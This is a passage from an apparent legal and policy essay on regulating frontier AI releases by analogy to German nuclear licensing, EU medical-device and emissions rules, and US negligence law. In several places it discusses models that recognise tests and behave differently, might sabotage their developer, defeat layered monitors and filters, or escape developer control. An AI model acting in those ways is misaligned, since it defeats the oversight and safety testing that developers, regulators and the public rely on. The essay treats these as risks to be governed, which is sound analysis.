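Under the doctrine of residual risk, society must bear a risk only if the authority can first conclude that damage is practically excluded. A risk does not become residual merely because the best tests cannot resolve it. A developer in an evidence gap therefore cannot rely on the doctrine by arguing that nobody knows how to read a model's aims and that this is a limit of human knowledge. If nobody knows whether a model would sabotage its developer, the authority lacks good grounds to think that it almost certainly would not.

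### Wyhl: suspected dangers and the role of the courts

Another nuclear power station was planned at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, where protesters occupied the site for nine months in 1975. In its judgment of 19 December 1985 on the plant, the Federal Administrative Court considered harms that science can neither confirm nor rule out.

The same court restated the position in Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), a judgment about a spent-fuel store at Brunsbüttel. Necessary precaution covers established dangers, suspected dangers and even a "potential for concern" (*Besorgnispotential*). Precaution is a single concept, so there is no weaker category for suspected dangers in which operators need only do what is convenient. The court said that some residual risk is inescapable and that even a remote probability of harm triggers the state's duty to protect people.

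This comes close to describing an evidence gap in legal terms. A regulator that cannot tell whether a hazard is real must treat the doubt as a reason for precaution. It may not wait for proof of danger, as it could under a rule that permits anything not shown to be harmful.

Wyhl also established that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own, according to a court letter quoted in IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a brief in a later reactor case. Under the 2008 judgment, judges check whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology when it decided. VGH München (2024), a Bavarian ruling on another fuel store, adds that if the authority did both, judges may review only whether its view of how much caution is enough was arbitrary. That court dismissed the neighbours' claim.

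Such limited review can still defeat a licence. The Brunsbüttel claimant, who lived about six kilometres from the store, argued that the authority had not properly dealt with the risk of terrorists crashing an airliner into the building or firing armour-piercing weapons at the casks. A lower court held that neighbours could not sue over such attacks. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed and sent the case back to the lower court, where the claimant won in 2013. Strahlentelex (2015) reports that the Federal Administrative Court upheld that ruling in January 2015 because safety evidence was missing. The claimant had first sued in February 2004, and by the 2013 ruling, according to OVG Schleswig (2013), the store already held nine casks.

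Under German law, therefore, scientists supply the findings, the authority decides how much risk is acceptable, and judges check how it reached its decision. Benda worried about the expert committees that write technical rules, because in practice those rules largely determine the state of the art and can freeze it. He wanted the committees to have a balanced range of scientific expertise, including minority views, but no seats for social groups, because such seats might turn the committees into rival parliaments. He also argued that courts should not treat the rules as binding until legislators had regulated how the committees are composed and how they work.

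That condition would matter for the register that Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to keep. If the Office adopted a list of recognised tests without clear rules on who may contest them, a court following Benda would have little reason to defer to the list. Benda discussed a useful compromise in which the law would presume that expert rules reflect the state of the art, but anyone could rebut that presumption with evidence. Someone who showed that models recognise a listed test could then challenge the test without waiting for the next edition of the list.

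### Where the AI Act and the Code fit

The Code's "best practice" resembles the generally recognised rules of technology, since both depend on what practitioners accept. Article 55's requirement that evaluations reflect the state of the art is closest to the middle German standard, *Stand der Technik*. The Code's own definition of the state of the art is somewhat stricter because it includes the forefront of research. Benda described the middle standard as the front of technical progress and the nuclear standard as the front of scientific progress, and the Code's definition covers some of both.

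But the nuclear standard also bars a project from going ahead when the necessary protection does not exist. Nothing in the Code's definition of the state of the art requires a developer to stop in that case. Eder and colleagues would count as state of the art only measures that providers can feasibly adopt, a limit that the Constitutional Court rejected for reactors. On their reading, the Code's duty to test belongs with the middle standard.

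A signatory faces something like the Kalkar rule when it decides on a release, because Measure 4.2 of the Code forbids it to proceed until it has determined that the risks are acceptable. For a reactor, German judges defer to the authority that makes this determination, a public body that is responsible for people's safety and earns nothing from the plant. Their reasons for deferring do not apply to an AI developer judging its own model.

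The AI Act also has no general licensing requirement. A German reactor cannot operate until an authority approves it, whereas an AI model can go on sale unless the AI Office intervenes, and the Office must justify stopping it. When evidence is lacking, this difference may matter more than the exact meaning of "state of the art".

Nuclear licensing can also proceed in steps. Kalkar's first permit covered part of the construction. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that the plant was a prototype, meant to inform a decision on industrial use that parliament would not take before the 1990s. A comparable system for AI might require one permit to train a model, another to use it inside the company and a third to sell it. A 1986 commentary on Wyhl, *Licensing procedure by steps, indemnity precaution, control by administrative courts*, describes stepwise licensing as important for other fields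 of law too. Stepwise licensing would suit frontier AI less well if each step took years, because a model can become obsolete within months.

### A weaker science of failure

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor will melt down from the measured failure rates of its parts, without observing many meltdowns. Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. The calculation would be wrong if a flood could disable every pump at once, so engineers also look for shared causes of failure. These estimates are far from perfect, and Benda noted that people generally treated technical risk analyses with reserve.

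AI developers cannot multiply failure rates in the same way. A company might have a filter, a monitor and limits on access, each of which misses one harmful action in 1,000 during tests. A misaligned model that understood all three could choose an action that gets past all of them. Because the developer cannot calculate the combined failure rate, it has to test the whole system. Even if the model never recognised a test, the 3/*n* rule would require about 30 million independent runs without harm to show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks.

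The Brunsbüttel judgment gives good reason to think that nuclear law is relevant to frontier AI, even though its standard presupposes a science that can establish what is necessary. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht recognised that terrorists act purposefully and are hard to predict, so the fixed limits that engineers use for ordinary accidents do not suit attacks. It called for a combined plan of protection by the operator and the state's security forces, but still required the authority to find that the risk was practically excluded. A model that works against its developer resembles a saboteur more than a faulty component, and under this approach the difficulty of predicting it would not lower the level of protection required.

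The comparison is weaker on how concrete a suspicion must be. German courts require neighbours who want to block a plant to describe a sufficiently probable course of events that could harm them. Physicists understood how a reactor could release radiation long before Wyhl, whereas researchers still disagree about whether and how a model might cause a catastrophe on its own. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe, but it showed that a model can leave the bounds its developer set, so the suspicion is no longer purely theoretical.

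### The standing example under the strictest standard

If a German-style authority had to license the model in the standing example, it would first ask which protections are necessary according to current science. For a model that may be able to cause a loss of control, the developer would presumably need either good evidence that the model will not try to, or safeguards that would hold if it did. The developer's tests cannot provide that evidence, so the authority would have to refuse a general release unless the developer could prove that the safeguards would hold.

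The developer could reply that science has not established what protection is necessary. Researchers might agree on the pressure a reactor's shell must withstand, but AI researchers have no comparable agreed figure. This is a fair criticism of the standard, and it would make the authority's reasons harder to write. But it does not help the developer much, because under Wyhl precaution also covers dangers that are only suspected. The authority could conclude that clean results from a test-aware model are not enough without knowing exactly which protection would be.

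Authorities would also have to consider future improvements in a model's abilities. In a 2012 judgment on a fuel store at the Unterweser power station, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht required authorities to consider foreseeable developments where they have enough data for at least a rough assessment. The case concerned protection against outside attack, but the reasoning also fits a model whose abilities will grow as customers connect it to better tools. Past gains from such tools would give an authority the data for a rough estimate.

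Refusing the release would be much easier to defend than approving it. An authority that wanted to approve it could try to classify the loss of control as a residual risk, and judges would give it considerable discretion. But it would still have to take account of the state of science, including the finding that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. If the authority relied on the clean test results and ignored that finding, a court could overturn the licence without deciding for itself whether the model was aligned.

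The authority might be able to license a narrower use. For example, it could allow twenty vetted customers to run the model on isolated systems, provided the developer showed that serious harm was practically excluded under those conditions. Engineers can inspect isolation, so it is easier to demonstrate than good intentions. The licence would in effect lapse as soon as customers connected the model to systems the authority had not assessed.

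Applied this way, the strictest standard could have stopped several of the most capable models of 2026 from reaching the public. Some of those models help to find security flaws and develop medicines, which gives weight to Marburger's argument about the risk of doing without a technology. He still held that the state must not permit new technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. He was writing about physical dangers from technical systems and set aside the effects of microelectronics on working life, so how far his principle applies to AI is a matter of judgement. It fits best where a model could cause large-scale physical harm, and hardly applies where the worst outcome is poorly written text.

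The Kalkar rule would also strengthen companies' incentive to fund the development of better tests, because they could not sell a model until an adequate test existed. A standard based on available methods can weaken that incentive.

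## Medical devices and industrial emissions: how regulators keep the standard current

The Kalkar judges left a licensing authority to work out, plant by plant, what current science required. Regulators can do some of that work in advance for a whole industry. For medical devices, the EU relies on technical standards and on independent reviewers who examine products before sale. For industrial pollution, the European Commission writes an official account of the best techniques in each industry with help from governments, companies and environmental groups, and factory permits must reflect that account.

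### A medical standard based on consensus

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". Manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, and add protections such as alarms only for risks that design cannot remove. Any remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

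The regulation never defines the state of the art. In *Nothing is binding. Everything is required*, Nistor (2022), a clinical expert on devices, counted 12 mentions of the phrase in the regulation. Nistor also noted that the German version refers to the latest state of knowledge, which sounds stricter than the English.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national officials meet under a Commission chair, has tried to fill the gap with legally non-binding guidance. Its *MDCG 2021-5 Rev. 1* draws on a definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They define the state of the art as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". It is what the field currently and generally accepts as good practice, and it "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution".

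Suppose surgeons have used a metal heart implant for fifteen years and know how often it fails. A company then develops an implant that dissolves once the heart has healed. The new implant is more advanced, but nobody knows how patients will fare ten years after the operation. Under the ISO and IEC definition, the metal implant remains the state of the art until the evidence for the new one has settled. This caution makes sense in medicine because a new design can fail long after the operation and surgeons cannot easily remove it.

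### How reviewers apply the standard

Before selling a riskier device, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that reviews devices under the supervision of national authorities. The manufacturer chooses the notified body, which must decide whether the device meets the regulation's requirements. The most recent technical standards are the usual evidence of the state of the art.

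These standards are strong evidence but not binding rules. The Medical Device Coordination Group distinguishes taking the state of the art into account from complying with it. A reviewer must consider the relevant harmonised standards even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow them, but cannot insist on any particular one. A manufacturer that uses its own solution must show that the solution satisfies the law, for instance through a more detailed risk assessment. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this freedom in its 2023 *Orona* ruling, reasoning that accepting only the measures in harmonised standards would prevent manufacturers from using equally safe alternatives and harm innovation.

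This is close to the compromise Benda discussed for German technical rules, except that a notified body judges any departure before the device goes on sale. The Code does not require outside approval before a release.

The main weakness of this process is that it is slow. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, consultants check the draft at three stages, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the finished standard in the EU's official journal. Only a cited standard gives manufacturers a presumption of conformity. The regulation has applied since May 2021, yet European Commission slides from no earlier than mid-2024 show only 26 cited standards, or 9 percent of those requested. For an artificial hip, Nistor found 45 to 70 relevant standards in 2022, none of them harmonised, along with 37 guidance documents. Reviewers can assess a device without harmonised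 standards, but the manufacturer then knows less in advance about what will satisfy them.

A standard can also keep its legal effect after it becomes outdated. In the 2017 *Global Garden Products* case, which the Medical Device Coordination Group summarises, the EU's General Court held that a manufacturer could keep relying on a cited machinery standard until the Commission explicitly withdrew the citation, even if a newer standard had replaced it. Applied to frontier AI, the same rule would protect a provider that relied on an outdated deception test.

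Public access to standards creates another difficulty for AI. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that EU citizens should have access to harmonised standards on toy safety. Deception tests may have to stay secret, so a harmonised standard for frontier models would do better to describe how to build and validate new tests than to publish the test questions.

### Devices with no state of the art

Consensus offers little help when a device is the first of its kind. The regulation still requires the manufacturer to list the parameters for judging, based on the state of the art in medicine, whether the device's benefits justify its risks. In *"An indicative list and specification of parameters" derived from State of Art*, a post on a forum for regulatory professionals, Grassmann (2024) complained that some manufacturers cannot do this, for example because their devices treat newly discovered diseases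 or have no standard test methods.

According to Grassmann, who runs a consultancy, a notified body advised taking values from a publication and claiming that they were the state of the art, and other manufacturers chose an irrelevant parameter because its published values were fairly consistent. This account comes from a single consultant who wanted legislators to delete the requirement, but the temptation it describes is plausible. A developer that has to present state-of-the-art evidence of alignment might choose whichever test gives stable scores, whether or not it measures alignment.

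Another participant in the discussion offered a solution, suggesting that an innovative device is ahead of the generally acknowledged state of the art and that its own clinical data will set the benchmark for later devices. This works only if the first device can lawfully reach patients.

Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Breakthrough Devices (BtX) under Regulations 2017/745 & 2017/746* (2025), a breakthrough device must be highly novel and likely to bring a significant benefit to people with a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The guidance acknowledges that uncertainty may grow with novelty, because similar devices provide less information about what could go wrong.

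The manufacturer must show with laboratory evidence that a device is safe enough before the first patient receives it in a trial. If no test standard exists, it must decide which aspects of performance are critical, set its own pass marks and write its own test protocols, including for worst-case conditions. It must also show that these methods are valid. For an implant meant to last for decades, it can simulate ageing but must plan to confirm the results with real-time data.

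Trials may then concentrate on safety and on short- and medium-term performance. Some longer-term evidence can be collected after the device is on the market, as long as existing data show an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer must justify each delay in collecting evidence and tell patients and users about the device's breakthrough status. Where necessary, it should aim to enrol a representative majority of patients in follow-up studies. The notified body can attach deadlines for these studies to the certificate, and may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer misses them.

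Suppose 300 patients receive a new heart implant and none dies because of it. By the 3/*n* rule, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that the implant kills fewer than about 1 in 100 patients. If half of these patients would otherwise die within a year, the implant is worth using, even though nobody knows how it will perform after a decade.

A frontier developer could borrow much of this approach by writing and validating its own tests, releasing the model first to closely monitored customers and accepting a deadline for producing better evidence. But the patients who bear the risk of a breakthrough implant also stand to gain from it and can refuse it, whereas a misaligned model could harm people who never used it. Follow-up also protects patients because faults usually appear in one patient at a time, so the notified body can act after the first few cases, but withdrawing a certificate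 would do little good after a model had escaped its developer's control.

Breakthrough status does not reduce the total evidence a manufacturer needs either. Under the guidance, it only changes when the manufacturer must supply some of that evidence. For the developer in the standing example, a restricted release would therefore be more like a clinical trial than an early sale.

Manufacturers can also get advice from panels of independent scientists and doctors, which aim to answer within 60 days. The European Medicines Agency's *Expert panel support for breakthrough medical devices* describes a free pilot programme that began on 28 April 2026 with certain high-risk devices. The agency expects to extend it to all classes of device in early 2027. The panels advise on laboratory evidence, trial design and follow-up before a manufacturer has spent years on its methods.

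The EU's medical device rules may soon change. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records that the Commission proposed amendments in December 2025. The European Parliament planned to vote on them in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

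### Best available techniques for factories

The Industrial Emissions Directive, *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), bases factory permits on "best available techniques" and defines each of the three words. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. WECOOP's *Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)*, a summary by an EU cooperation project with Central Asia, gives the other two definitions. "Techniques" include the equipment in a plant and how operators design, build, maintain, run and close it. "Available" techniques are those the industry could adopt on the necessary scale under economically and technically viable conditions.

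Separate definitions make disagreements easier to settle. A company that objects to a new filter has to say whether the filter works poorly, costs too much or has never run in a full-sized plant, and each objection calls for different evidence. The European Union's criteria for choosing techniques include success "on an industrial scale" and changes in scientific knowledge.

A bureau in the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinates the drafting of a reference document for each industry. National governments, companies and environmental groups exchange data on how plants perform and what the techniques cost. The document's conclusions, its most important part, describe the techniques and give the range of emissions that plants achieve with them in normal operation, averaged over a set period. National representatives vote on the conclusions before the Commission adopts them.

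Suppose a group drafting the document for glassworks finds that furnaces with a certain filter emit 5 to 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas. An authority issuing a permit must then normally set a limit no higher than 20 milligrams. The operator can use that filter or any other method that keeps the dust below the limit. The authority can allow higher emissions if meeting the range would cost far more than the environmental benefit justifies, for example because of a plant's location.

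If the local air would breach a legal quality standard even with the best available techniques in use, the authority must demand more than those techniques can achieve. The operator may then be unable to run the plant as planned. Like the Code, the directive separates the duty to use certain methods from the duty to achieve a certain result. Unlike a supervisor applying the Code, however, a pollution authority can compare its measurements with a numerical legal limit.

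The directive has a separate category for "emerging techniques", which are novel methods that could protect the environment better, or equally well at lower cost, if developed commercially. According to the European Commission, amendments in 2024 extended the conclusions to cover these techniques and their associated emission levels. A promising method can therefore appear in the conclusions before it counts as available.

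The system closely involves industry experts in its work, as the European Union noted in a recital to the 2024 amendments. Companies hold much of the data on costs and performance, but they also benefit from a generous range. Environmental groups and governments can challenge the companies more easily when plants measure the same pollutant in the same units.

### Consensus and the forefront

The three definitions would give different answers for the earlier example of the fixed sabotage tasks, the disguised tasks and the university group's work on a model's internal activity. Under the medical definition, the fixed tasks would probably remain the state of the art until the field accepted the disguised ones. Under the industrial definition, the disguised tasks could qualify once they had worked on full-sized models at a reasonable cost, even if only one company used them, and the university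 group's method would be an emerging technique. The Code's "forefront" wording would also favour the disguised tasks, possibly from the day the laboratory published them.

"Generally acknowledged" refers to what a field has agreed on, and "forefront" to what its leaders have found since. Relying on consensus protects people from methods that look good in one study and fail in the next. But consensus is a poor guide to testing frontier models, because newer models may recognise a test by the time the field has agreed on it. A test from the forefront can be wrong, and few people will have had time to find out.

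The industrial definition is a sensible middle course because it requires a technique to have worked at full scale without requiring most companies to use it. For AI, working at full scale might mean that a second team had run the test on a current frontier model and got similar results. Regulators could list newer methods as emerging so that providers know which to prepare for. The register that Eder and colleagues propose could use the same two categories.

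### Adapting the systems to models replaced every few months

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the expert panels for medical devices took 60 days to decide whether a model was a breakthrough and another 60 to advise on its tests, the next model would be out before they finished.

Device regulators have a partial answer for products that contain AI. The Medical Device Coordination Group refers to predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers use to manage later modifications predictably. A reviewer could similarly approve a frontier developer's testing procedure, together with limits on how far the next model may differ from the last. A model that recognised far more often than its predecessor that it was being tested, or whose written reasoning had become harder to monitor, would exceed those limits and need a full review. But developers often cannot predict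 what a new model will be able to do, so the largest changes are the hardest to describe in advance.

The industrial system is much slower. The legislators who adopted the directive wanted the Commission to aim to update each reference document within eight years, and existing plants have four years to meet new conclusions. A technique shown to work just after one document appeared might not affect an existing plant's permit for about twelve years. That would be far too late for AI, but much of the delay exists because factories are expensive to rebuild, whereas a developer can often adopt a new test within weeks. Regulators could divide an AI reference document into short chapters, revise each one when the evidence changed, and apply the revision from the next model release.

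The drafters of a frontier AI standard would also need comparable measurements. Emissions drafters can rank two dust filters because every plant reports dust in milligrams per cubic metre. GovAI and Martino Lena found that frontier developers use different baselines and count refusals differently, so the AI drafters would first have to agree on what to measure and how. Even then, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that does not arise when inspectors measure a factory's emissions.

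The drafting group would be hard to assemble because few companies make frontier models and each would know most about its own. A reference document for factories, by contrast, can draw on data from many plants. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply independent data if their agreements let them share it with the drafters.

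## The T. J. Hooper: negligence law when a whole industry falls short

Device and emissions regulators try to set the standard before anyone sells a product or runs a plant. Under American negligence law, a judge or jury usually decides after an accident whether the defendant took reasonable care, roughly the care a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same situation. This rule already covers frontier developers, because it applies even if nobody has written an AI standard. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung write that these companies owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. They can be liable for carelessness in developing, storing or releasing a system.

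In 1932, in a case about two tugs, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether a company takes reasonable care if it does only what most of its industry does.

### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter. By noon the next day a gale was blowing, and the last barge in each tow sprang a leak and eventually sank.

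Radio forecasts from Arlington had helped persuade the masters of four other tows to wait behind the breakwater. The evening forecast was worse than the morning one and predicted "fresh to strong" winds. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed it because the only radio sets aboard were privately owned and out of order. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

The owners of the coal and the barges sued. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the appeal court upheld a finding that the tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote the court's opinion (Hand, 1932).

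The difficulty was that hardly any company equipped its tugs with radios. Hand noted, in the part of the opinion that *The T.J. Hooper* (Whitney) reprints, that only one shipping line did so. He thought this was enough, because a suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges obvious protection. Since some operators had thought radios necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others "too slack".

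### Custom and "new and available devices"

Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. If nearly every tug master ties up a barge the same way, that is good evidence that the method is sound. But a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) write in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that courts expect a firm to know at least what is customary in its industry and may require it to do more.

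Some judges have read the case more narrowly. In 1972 a federal court in Ohio, citing Hand, wrote that judges override an industry's custom only when later technological developments make it look negligent. Even on that reading, a developer that kept using the fixed sabotage tasks after a rival had published the disguised ones would have a weak defense, because the better test, like the radio, would be new, available and cheap.

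The developer in the running example has a better argument than the tug owners did, because no available test can show that its model is aligned. Hand did not expect tug owners to invent the radio. If his rule covers only devices that a firm could have bought or copied, it requires nothing more of a developer that has run every published test.

Stopping behind the breakwater would have saved the barges. A radio was useful because a master who heard the forecast would have stopped there. A developer without a reliable test can still stop. But just as a towing company can't keep its tugs in port every time it lacks a forecast, a developer can't hold back every model about which some doubt remains. Whether waiting is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

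In a less famous part of the opinion, Hand also found the two barges unseaworthy. He accepted that a gale can open weak spots "which no diligence can discover", but barges carry pumps for that reason, and the pumps on both had failed. The owner had to prepare for the effects of a hidden flaw even if it could not have found the flaw. Seaworthiness is a separate legal standard from negligence, but the reasoning carries over well to a misaligned model that passes its tests. Its developer would need monitoring and access limits that work when the hidden flaw appears.

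### Weighing a precaution against a risk

Hand later explained how to decide which precautions a firm owes in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge in New York Harbor, broke loose after two men had adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

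He weighed the probability of the accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution for which *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Leaving the barge unattended might be fine on a calm night in an empty harbour, but *P* rises when a storm is coming or crews are constantly shifting other barges around it, and the owner then owes more care.

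Custom still had a small role, and Hand thought it might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. But he also cited an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in Provincetown Harbor with nobody aboard, even though ships there were customarily left unattended.

Invented numbers show how the formula applies to the standing example. Suppose a general release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm in the six months before better tests arrive, for an expected harm of $100 million. The developer could instead limit the model to twenty vetted customers for those six months. Suppose this cuts the probability by nine-tenths, averting $90 million of expected harm, and costs $60 million, counting the company's lost profit and the benefits other customers go without. The burden is smaller than the expected harm averted, so the developer has a duty to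 take this precaution.

It does not necessarily have a duty to delay release completely. Withholding the model from everyone would remove the last $10 million of expected harm. If that costs $150 million in total, it costs $90 million more than restricted release, which far exceeds the additional harm it would prevent.

Counting the benefits that customers would lose makes a real difference to such calculations. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law partly on this ground in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A general-purpose model can help many people who pay its developer little or nothing, and a negligence court can take that benefit into account.

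### When the probability is uncertain by a factor of a thousand

Nobody could credibly claim to know that the chance was 1 in 1,000. Suppose experts agree only that it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

| Chance of harm from general release | Expected harm averted by restricting release (burden $60 million) | Further harm averted by withholding the model (extra burden $90 million) | What the developer owes |
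|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.9 million | $0.1 million | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000 | $90 million | $10 million | Restricted release |
| 1 in 100 | $900 million | $100 million | Withholding |

Under the formula, restricting release is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above 1 in 1,500. The experts can't say whether it is, so the formula could support either restricting release or allowing it.

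One approach is to average the two ends of the range. If they seem equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 200. Restricting release then averts about $450 million of expected harm for $60 million, while withholding the model averts only about $50 million more for an extra $90 million. Even a 7 percent chance that the higher figure is right would justify the restriction, because the high end accounts for most of the average. Averaging therefore favours caution when the chance of a very large loss is unknown, though often a fairly cheap form of caution.

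A court might not treat it this way. The injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was careless, and the defence could argue that an expert who can't choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 has no reliable method. If that argument succeeded, the evidence gap would protect the developer. Jurors could also overestimate the risk, since people who have just heard about a disaster may find it hard to believe that its odds were 1 in 100,000. In any case, juries rarely calculate, and under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they consider only how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

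To help injured people with this problem, Ramakrishnan proposes that judges let the jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model stealing someone's property. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care or lose the case. Measure 4.2 of the Code also puts the burden on the developer, but before release.

### Whether releasing a model can itself be negligent

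If no better test exists, the only precautions left are to release the model less widely or not at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can require a developer not to release. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts ask what extra precautions a defendant should have taken during an activity, not whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. When a model fails in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, "there is simply no reasonable precaution" for the court to name.

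Everyday cases partly support him. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the grocery store exposes more pedestrians to danger, yet few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Courts can also rule that a company owes no duty when the complaint is about its decision to make a certain product at all.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court could just as easily describe a risky release as a lack of care in developing and releasing models. He also cites cases in which judges treated the decision to go ahead as the possible fault. *Lance v. Wyeth*, a prescription drug case, held that a company violates its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to take. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania repeated that holding in *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014). In a British case from 1951, Lord Reid said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where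 the game creates a substantial risk to others.

These precedents show that the claim is possible, but they support it less than they appear to. The Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that is bad for every patient, whereas a frontier model may be excellent for most of its users and still put everyone at some risk. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting a passer-by was so small.

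Ramakrishnan also argues from social norms. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but they have not accepted that a company may release a potentially dangerous system because its behaviour is hard to predict. He found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants all said they had taken reasonable precautions, presumably because their lawyers expect juries to dislike the other argument.

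Restricted release largely avoids this dispute. A developer that limits its model to twenty vetted customers is still releasing models, only more carefully, just as a tug master who shelters for a night is still in the towing business. The precaution is also plainly available, since Anthropic took it with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Hand accepted one shipping line's use of radios as enough to show availability. Weil's objection is much stronger against a claim that the developer should have released nothing, and a court would probably want clear evidence of danger before accepting that claim.

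### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would prefer strict liability, which makes people liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which fall under this rule because they are uncommon and remain risky even when done carefully. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI should be treated the same way because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also makes the case for strict liability in a summary of a model bill. There is some precedent for applying the rule to poorly understood technology. Hurwitz and Lu note that early aviation counted as an abnormally dangerous activity.

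Under strict liability, the state of the art would no longer affect whether a developer is liable. A company that had run the best available tests would owe as much for the same harm as one that had run none. Developers could still choose to release a model whose risks were uncertain, but they would have to pay for any harm it caused.

American courts may be reluctant to go this far without legislation. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. The current *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes activities in common use from the rule. If many companies soon build models with dangerous capabilities, building them may count as common use.

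He also argues that strict liability works badly when the harm could exceed the company's assets. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent chance. The advanced regime averts another $1 billion of expected harm for an extra $40 million, so Hand's formula requires it. But the company can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the upgrade reduces its expected liability by just $25 million. Under negligence, the upgrade could free the company from liability altogether, saving it the $50 million of expected liability it would face under the basic regime.

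The example also shows, though Ramakrishnan does not stress it, that a court can set the negligence standard at the right level and still leave a purely self-interested developer better off ignoring it. A third, comprehensive regime costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent chance. Hand's formula requires this regime too, because it averts a further $800 million of expected harm for another $150 million. Yet even complete freedom from liability would not repay the company for adopting it.

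### What compliance proves

Breaking a safety statute can by itself prove carelessness, a rule known as negligence per se. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, in Lawfare, gives traffic laws as an example. Following a law or code gives developers less certainty. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases about technology and found that noncompliance with a standard is rarely enough on its own to prove negligence, and that compliance almost never conclusively disproves it. The main exception is when a federal rule displaces state negligence law, as happens with some medical devices.

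No such rule sets the standard of care for frontier AI. Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to piece one together from various sources. California's law on frontier developers is mainly about disclosure, so complying with it would be little evidence that a particular release was reasonable.

A signatory to the EU's Code could offer its compliance to an American jury as evidence of care. The injured person could use the same Code to show that a skipped measure was feasible, or that the company knew about the risk. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will let AI standards define the duty of care, because standards usually follow long experience of accidents and the AI standards were written before that experience. Courts also judge care by what people knew at the time, so a deception test published in December would be weak evidence of whether a release that September was careless.

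In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a 2025 case about a fatal crash, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard that classifies driving systems by how much supervision they need. Tesla wanted to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The jury still ordered the company to pay damages. The case is only a modest example of how little a standard may do to settle liability, because this one sets no safety requirements.

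A company's own safety policy can be evidence for either side in a negligence case. Following the policy suggests that the company took care, but one company can't set its own legal standard any more than the towing industry could. If the company broke its policy, that suggests it knew of a precaution and was able to take it. Companies would write weaker policies if every breach automatically counted as negligence, which is a good reason to treat policies only as evidence.

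A lawyer suing a competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI could cite their recent pauses as evidence that pausing is feasible, much as Hand cited the one shipping line with radios. That evidence would be limited, because a company that can pause training for a few weeks may be unable to hold back a finished model for a year.

### Early lawsuits and proposed standards

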